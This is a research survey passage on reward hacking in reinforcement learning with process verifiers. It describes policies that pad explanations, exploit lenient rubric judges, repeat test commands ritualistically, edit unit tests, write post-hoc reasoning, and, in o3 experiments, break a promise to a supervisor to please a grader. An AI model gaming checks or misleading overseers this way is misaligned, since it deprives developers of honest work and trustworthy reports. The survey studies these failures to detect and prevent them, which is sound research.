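Each policy started as the same copy of Qwen3-4B, already fine-tuned on another model's explanations, and was then trained for 150 steps. The researchers then tested it on 96 requests to gates that it hadn't seen in training. The average true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | Average over-rating | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
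|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Answer | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
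| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

Training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the check's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number mentioned rose from 6.0 early in the first run to 7.5 at the end, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second run. One late explanation attributed a blocked email to eight features, only three of which mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 0.375, so its true reward was 0.55, but the sufficiency check gave it 1. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

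The recall check led to the same behaviour, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. This is good evidence that a process verifier needs some penalty for irrelevant material.

The first sufficiency run ended 0.204 below the exact-reward average. About two thirds of that difference was improvement the policy missed, and only 0.064 was a fall from the starting level.

With the answer check, every rollout in a group got the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, so those steps gave the policy no training signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it began. This is an extreme case, because the prompt already contains the decision and the policy only has to repeat it. On a hard mathematics problem, an answer check would give rollouts different rewards much more often.

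The outdated checker did no clear harm, because it mostly ranked explanations correctly even though it scored them far too low.

Claude Haiku did no measurable harm either. The researchers had informally expected the policy to hack it because Haiku over-rated explanations at the start of training, but the audit had found few errors in its rankings. This is only one run, and Haiku's task was easy. It listed the features an explanation mentioned, and a program compared them with the exact reasons. A judge that has to decide whether an argument is valid has far more opportunity to make mistakes.

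### Did the audit predict the damage?

Let $s$ be the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps with any signal. The researchers found that the loss of true reward, compared with the exact-reward runs, was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for checkers that over-rate explanations and $\beta = 0.77$ for those that under-rate them. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, compared with the actual 0.204. For the answer check it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

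They fitted the formula after these runs finished, so the close match is weak evidence of how well it predicts new ones. They also measured the table's selection errors after the first set of runs, in a second audit that used the training gates. The original audit used a single gate but gave similar values for the sufficiency check (0.208) and the answer check (0.504).

Arunkumar and colleagues explain the two values of $\beta$ in terms of what the policy can learn. An optimistic checker rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can move towards, while a pessimistic one mostly loses training signal by scoring good behaviour too low. If a checker can't be accurate, they recommend making it too strict rather than too lenient.

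The comparison isn't quite fair, because the only pessimistic checkers with a high selection error were the noisy ones, whose errors are random. The outdated checker and Claude Haiku make systematic errors, but both had low selection errors. The study therefore didn't test a pessimistic checker whose systematic errors lead to a high selection error, such as one that rejects every unfamiliar method. Even random errors, at a rate of 15%, reduced true reward about as much as the sufficiency check did.

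### What replicated

The researchers then rewrote the training program in a different framework, PyTorch, and repeated the experiments with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. They varied the numerical precision, the number of trainable weights and the amount of prior training, and recorded their predictions before each set of runs.

The general pattern held. The sufficiency check led to a lower true reward than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policies again padded their explanations. The recall check caused more damage than the sufficiency check (0.122 against 0.083), and the outdated and coarse checkers again caused almost none. Damage also rose faster with selection error for optimistic checkers than for pessimistic ones.

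The size of the damage didn't replicate. The sufficiency check caused average damage of 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. In the first set of new runs, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency check and 0.389 for the answer check, but the actual values were 0.084 and 0.033. Three technical explanations were ruled out, and the cause of the difference remains unknown. So the audit is useful for deciding which of two checkers is riskier, but not for estimating how much damage either will do.

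A policy may also need some skill before it can hack a checker. Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing to the sufficiency check after brief fine-tuning, but 0.087 after longer fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested the trained models on five real access policies from public code collections. The model that had learned to pad got the highest average $F_1$, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward. These differences could be due to chance, but padding lowers $F_1$ only slightly when most features matter. If seven of ten features matter, mentioning all ten gives an $F_1$ of 0.82. The precision term therefore protects against padding only when a solution could contain a lot of irrelevant material.

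The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and all learned the same kind of task. In the original experiments, the researchers ran the answer check, the recall check, the judge and two of the three noise levels only once each.

Most developers also couldn't run this audit as described, because they have no exact reward to compare with. They could label a few hundred outputs by hand instead. The audit would still find only the exploits someone had thought to include. It caught padding because one of the six templates mentioned every feature.

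### How policies exploit rubric judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger judges as a substitute for the true reward on open-ended questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a rubric that language models had generated from reference responses. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge marked as met. Most criteria concern what a response says rather than the steps of an argument, but judges make the same kind of decision when they match a solution to a marking scheme.

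The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. For medical questions this share rose from 39% to 65%, and for science questions from 63% to 75%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

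These percentages probably exaggerate how much hacking the policy learned. As a policy runs out of real improvements, the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a growing share of its new verdicts, even if the policy isn't exploiting them more often. Better evidence is the medical policy's HealthBench score, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

GPT-5.4 then described why each wrongly accepted criterion had passed, and the researchers sorted the 53,447 cases into three groups:

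- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. A response might name a drug's side effect without giving the required warning about it.
- In 35%, the judge accepted something that the response had only implied, or a claim without its required explanation.
- In 29%, the response covered the right topic but didn't make the specific claim, or made a related claim instead.

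Every judge had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, but this didn't prevent the most common error. The mix of errors barely changed during training. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

### What a stronger judge doesn't fix

With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's scores stayed close. The panel still unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the newly accepted criteria, but this share didn't grow. On HealthBench, the medical policy kept improving until the end of training.

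The rubrics themselves were still exploitable. When the judges on the panel used the rubrics to compare the trained medical policy's responses with the original model's, they preferred the trained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

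About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. Much like the recall check in the access-gate experiments, these rubrics reward coverage and hardly penalise anything extra, so the policy learned to write longer responses with more claims, including more false ones.

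A stronger judge reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points for medical responses with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. For science responses, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or giving such criteria more weight, but they didn't test either idea. It's hard to say how much of the decline is real, because the judges that compared whole responses may simply have penalized long ones. The researchers also trained only once with each combination of judge and subject.

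### Ritual behaviour in agents

An agent that works on a computer can produce evidence of work it hasn't done. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), the agent fixes software bugs and completes other tasks by running commands. It first writes a plan, which a larger model turns into formal conditions for each stage. Programs and a language model judge then check whether the agent has met them.

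One condition might require the agent to try a fix, test it and try again. The policy learned that it could satisfy the judge by running the same test command repeatedly without changing anything in between. The researchers call this ritualistic behaviour. They added separate rules, checked by a program at every step, that penalise behaviour such as issuing a third identical command in a row, running commands that do nothing, writing scripts that only print fixed text, and repeating a command when nothing has changed. The policy gets no reward for obeying these rules, so it can't exploit them to raise its score.

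To test this guard, they trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps, one with it and one without. The copy with the guard fixed 56.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the other fixed 49.4%. The copy without the guard repeated commands 67% more often than before training, while the copy with it almost stopped repeating them. The count of repeated commands uses the same rules as the penalty, so it would miss any ritual those rules don't cover. The difference in bugs fixed is better evidence because hidden tests determine whether a bug is fixed.

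Wang and colleagues also limit how much the stage checks can affect the reward. Each step in a solution that passes the final tests gets 1 point, plus 0.5 if its stage met its conditions or minus 0.5 if it didn't. Each step in a failed solution gets −1, plus or minus 0.2 on the same basis. Before the penalties, a step in a failed solution therefore gets at most −0.8, while a step in a successful one gets at least 0.5. But if every solution in a group fails, which ones training favours depends on the stage checks, so rituals can still be rewarded on the hardest tasks.

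Since the policy writes the plan, it could also make the checks easier by planning less. The researchers base the reward for planning only on the final test result, which removes the direct incentive to do this.

### When the policy can find the reference

A process verifier needs the reference trace, but the policy must not have access to it. If the trace leaked, the policy could copy every step and get full recall and full precision. It would then pass even a perfect comparison without solving the problem, just as a leaked answer lets it pass an answer check.

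Leaks are a practical problem in software tasks because the correct fix often already exists in the project's history. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes precautions taken in training an open model with 501 billion parameters. The developers deleted the later project history and any other files that could reveal the reference solution. They also ran the policy's final code in a separate environment so the policy couldn't tamper with the tests. The report's coding tasks use tests instead of reference traces, but the same precautions would apply to either.

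For some tasks, they removed a working feature from a program and asked the policy to rebuild it. Compiled files could still contain the feature after its source code was deleted, so they rebuilt those files, searched for remaining copies, and had other AI agents try to recover the missing code and use it to pass the tests.

For tasks in a computer terminal, an agent received a list of known hacks and tried to earn full reward without solving the task. Every task on which it succeeded was discarded. Other checks confirmed that the reference solution passed five times out of five and that doing nothing always failed.

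Even after this filtering, the policy found new hacks during training. A judge examined each solution that passed the tests, and the developers updated the judge's instructions as new hacks appeared. They also removed tasks where they had seen a successful hack. Reflection AI monitored the policy's private reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but didn't use those signs as a training reward.

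### Fuzzing the checker

Programmers often test software by feeding it large numbers of strange inputs, a method called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to programs that check mathematical answers, code and tool calls (structured commands a language model uses to operate other software). Each test compared a checker containing deliberate bugs with a stricter version. If the buggy checker accepted an output that the strict one rejected, the output was a possible exploit.

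The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. Requiring the solution to mark its final answer cut the mathematics error rate from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero. For code, ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests had the same effect.

A simple search over a fixed set of templates found an exploit in the buggy mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 out of 100 trials. When a small learning algorithm repeatedly favoured the templates with the highest reward, the average reward for mathematics rose to about 0.97, but only about 15% of the answers passed the strict checker.

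The strict checkers accepted no wrong outputs, but this is less impressive because Ray built them to reject these kinds of errors. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 supposedly wrong answers, all of which contained the correct value without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on whether the task requires the final answer to be marked. The open-source program jsonschema accepted none of the 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A fuzzing test therefore also needs correct outputs, to detect checkers that reject everything.

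Ray didn't train a language model or test a process verifier. The method could be applied to a process verifier by padding a good solution, removing a necessary step or adding a false claim, and checking whether the score moves in the right direction. Like the audit of the access-gate checkers, this would find only weaknesses that the tests cover.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that developers can't detect remaining hacks from accumulating training data without some other information about correctness. They considered a verifier that returns 0 or 1 and accepts every correct output, but also some wrong ones.

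Imagine two worlds with the same verifier, where every output it accepts is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both, so training leaves the same record of prompts, outputs, gradients and weights. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. Similarly, no method that relies only on the record can guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct outputs, because it would do the same thing if we swapped the labels "correct" and "hacked" on the accepted outputs.

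The proof assumes that the verifier's verdicts are the only information available about correctness. A person who reads the outputs can see that an opening brace isn't a solution, but that knowledge doesn't come from the verdicts.

The researchers also derived when hacking grows. Let $q$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected outputs, which are the directions in which to change the weights to make each kind more likely. In an idealised model of training with very small steps, $q$ increases exactly when

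$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$. All else being equal, a policy that already hacks often is therefore more likely to hack even more often.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that seems to contradict the proof. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. Across four training runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, even though it doesn't use the panel. The measure works only if a policy that can read the rubric genuinely tries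 to satisfy it, and the training record can't confirm that assumption. A policy that had learned to game rubrics might well violate it.

Moya and colleagues instead add a limited number of reliable labels. During training, they audit some of the outputs that the verifier accepts and adjust each update to make the wrong ones less likely. They remove any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate rises, so any probability the wrong outputs lose goes to correct ones.

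They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. Its task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier digits were wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, 30% of them hacked. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% were correct.

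The result with partial auditing is more useful than the one with full auditing, because anyone who can audit every answer could use the audits as the reward. When the researchers audited only a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were still correct. This requires far less auditing, but a quarter of all accepted answers would still be a great many in ordinary training. The test was also easy because it had one obvious hack that was common from the start, and audits could easily miss a rare one.

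## Does a trace that passes the check show how the answer was reached?

The hacks described so far were visible in the output as padding, invented claims or repeated commands. But a policy can also find an answer by a shortcut and then write a sound solution that leads to it. A process verifier checks only what the policy writes, so it would give this solution a full score. Whether that matters depends on how people use the trace.

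### Three properties of a trace

The steps in a trace can each be valid, they can together establish the answer, and they can be what produced it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer.

A trace can have some of these properties without the others, as in these four ways of reaching 77 in the primes problem:

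| What the policy does | Each step is valid | The steps establish the answer | The steps produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the four reference steps as it writes them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers 77, then writes the four reference steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembers 77, correctly adds the primes below 10, then states 77 | Yes | No | No |
| Lists 1 as a prime, but leaves it out when adding | No | No | Yes |

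The policies in the top two rows write the same text, so any process verifier gives them the same score. More generally, a policy's average reward depends only on how likely it is to write each output, so two policies with the same output probabilities earn the same reward even if their networks compute those outputs differently. A process verifier can therefore test whether the steps are valid and whether they establish the answer, but not whether the steps produced the answer.

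### Correct answers with invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics* because ordinary prose is hard to check exactly. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to write a search trace and then a path through the maze. The training traces came from A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program replayed each trace and rejected it if it broke the algorithm's rules, for example by entering a wall, or if the final path wasn't the one the search had found.

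One model learned from 500,000 mazes without loops. On new mazes of the same kind, it found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. Another model learned from mazes with randomly placed walls. It found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and only 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace. Across all the test mazes, 7% to 8% of the two models' traces followed the rules of A* but led to a different path from the one the model gave as its answer. A verifier that checked only the individual steps would have accepted these traces.

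The researchers then trained new models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, so the traces had the right format but were useless as directions. On mazes without loops, the new model found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained without traces. On mazes with random walls, the model trained on swapped traces found a correct path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces were valid. Evidently, writing a trace helped these models find the path without describing how they found it.

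Next, the researchers trained the models further with GRPO. For the random-wall model that had learned from correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all its outputs with both a correct path and a valid trace therefore fell from about 46% to 39%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, about 98% of correct paths still had valid traces. The researchers had an exact trace checker but didn't try it as a reward, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the decline in the random-wall model.

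I'd be cautious about applying the swapped-trace result to ordinary language models. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which was already trained on a large amount of text, and they describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models. But on one set of unfamiliar mazes, only correct traces helped. The model scored 99.3% after training with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with no traces.

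### Fewer visible errors

Most tasks have no exact trace checker. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) instead used GPT-4o to check a small model's solutions to grade-school problems. They trained the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. GPT-4o then translated each solution into formal logic and looked for errors: false premises, wrong rules, arithmetic mistakes and badly formatted answers. They called a solution coherent if its answer was correct and GPT-4o found none of these errors.

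On problems the model solved only after training, about 85% of its solutions were coherent. On problems it could already solve, coherence rose to as much as 96%. The researchers stress that coherence isn't evidence of a valid proof, because a solution with no obvious slip can still fail to establish its answer.

Even the improvement in coherence is uncertain. Only correct answers could count as coherent, so on problems the model had failed before training, its starting score was 0% by definition. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. Half of the solutions in that test had no errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50%.

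### Answers settled before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside the network to see when the answer was determined, which neither of the studies above did. They tested five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state just before it began to write its reasoning.

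On the three tasks involving historical errors, social judgements and sports, the probes predicted the answer well for almost every model. They did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy the most. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

The researchers also altered a model's internal state to push it towards the wrong answer. The model often changed its answer and sometimes invented facts to support the new one. In one example, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. A process verifier could catch that claim. But when a model has settled on a correct answer, it can usually defend that answer with true statements, and the verifier would find no errors in them.

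Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. This test can mislead, because an answer can respond to a changed step even if the model didn't need the original step to reach it. In the same experiments, the models barely needed their reasoning on the task about historical errors, yet when the researchers replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers.

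In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could identify the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult multi-step questions, the models seemed to work out much more of the answer as they wrote. This is somewhat reassuring for process verification, which developers mostly want for hard problems.

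### A shortcut with a matching trace

In the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found, the derivation had visibly failed before the right number appeared. A process verifier gives such a solution a low score, so training favours solutions without this gap between derivation and answer. The policy can close the gap by learning to derive the answer, or by learning to write a convincing derivation of an answer it already has.

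The second option is especially easy if the policy trains on the same problems many times. It may memorize a whole solution that matches the reference trace, which would earn full marks just as copying a leaked trace would. The developers would then learn little about whether the policy can solve a new problem.

One way to find out is to change the problem. A policy that can add the primes below 20 should also be able to add those below 30 and get 129, while one that has only memorised the solution for 77 will probably fail. Helff and colleagues' renamed trains worked in much the same way. This kind of test shows whether the policy has a method that works on other problems, but not which method it used on the original one.

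Reference traces can also be written from a known answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that such traces may merely justify the answer. If the steps are valid, a trace like this can still be used to check solutions. But it may be a poor guide to finding the answer, and a policy trained to match it may learn to justify answers rather than find them.

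### When a valid argument is enough

For many uses, it doesn't matter whether the trace shows how the answer was reached. Mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it, and nobody rejects a proof because its author guessed first. If every step follows and the last one is the theorem, the theorem is proved. Similarly, an auditor can repeat a tax calculation, and a proof can show that code meets its specification, regardless of how the calculation or code was produced. In these cases, training a policy to write valid arguments is worthwhile even if the arguments give no information about what happened inside the network.

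Nwadike and colleagues point out that in debugging, teaching and agents that use tools, one wrong step can cause problems later even if the final answer is right. They also argue that validity is better evidence of reasoning ability than faithfulness, since a trace can faithfully record bad reasoning.

The objection is much stronger when people read a trace as evidence of motive or method. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier and writes that it chose the cheapest one. An auditor can confirm that the supplier was the cheapest, but not that price was the reason. The agent might have picked the first name on the list and then noticed that it was the cheapest. If so, it may pick the first name next time even when another supplier is cheaper.

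In the access-gate experiments, the reasons belonged to the gate, a separate set of known rules, so a program could check them exactly. Developers have no comparable list of a policy's own reasons. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can also make it less informative to monitors, and Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that flawed rewards for outputs alone can do the same. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can also make reasoning more informative.

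### Policies that follow the grader

Motive matters because a policy might produce valid work only when it expects a grader to reward it. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a way to measure this motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to follow the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour.

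The researchers didn't rely on the model's written reasoning. Their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls it "a poor systematic measurement tool". In one set of tests, two versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So they took some of those actions without writing about the grader.

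Instead, they changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain feature $f$ (such as a style of code) and developers who prefer the opposite, written $\neg f$. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy's outputs have the feature, then the measure is

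$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{developers prefer } \neg f) - R(\text{grader prefers } \neg f,\ \text{developers prefer } f)$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers gave the grader and the developers opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it. They also avoided simply stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

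They applied this to versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training.

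Training that teaches a model to hack seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, rewarding it for passing unit tests without checking its process, and the model had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

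The evidence that the gap grew during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But they used the same method on the early and late versions, so a general bias in the documents can't easily explain the growth.

A process verifier is also a grader, so a reward-seeking policy that believes the verifier rewards valid steps has a reason to write them. Its traces may look identical to those of a policy that does what its developers want. The two could behave very differently once the reward-seeking policy believes that nobody is checking its steps, or that the checker rewards something else. High process scores during training can't rule this out, even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

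Højmark and colleagues didn't compare outcome rewards with process rewards, so it's unclear which would make a policy more reward-seeking. A good process verifier rewards behavior the developers don't want less often, which might weaken reward-seeking. But detailed criteria also give the policy more to learn about what its grader rewards.
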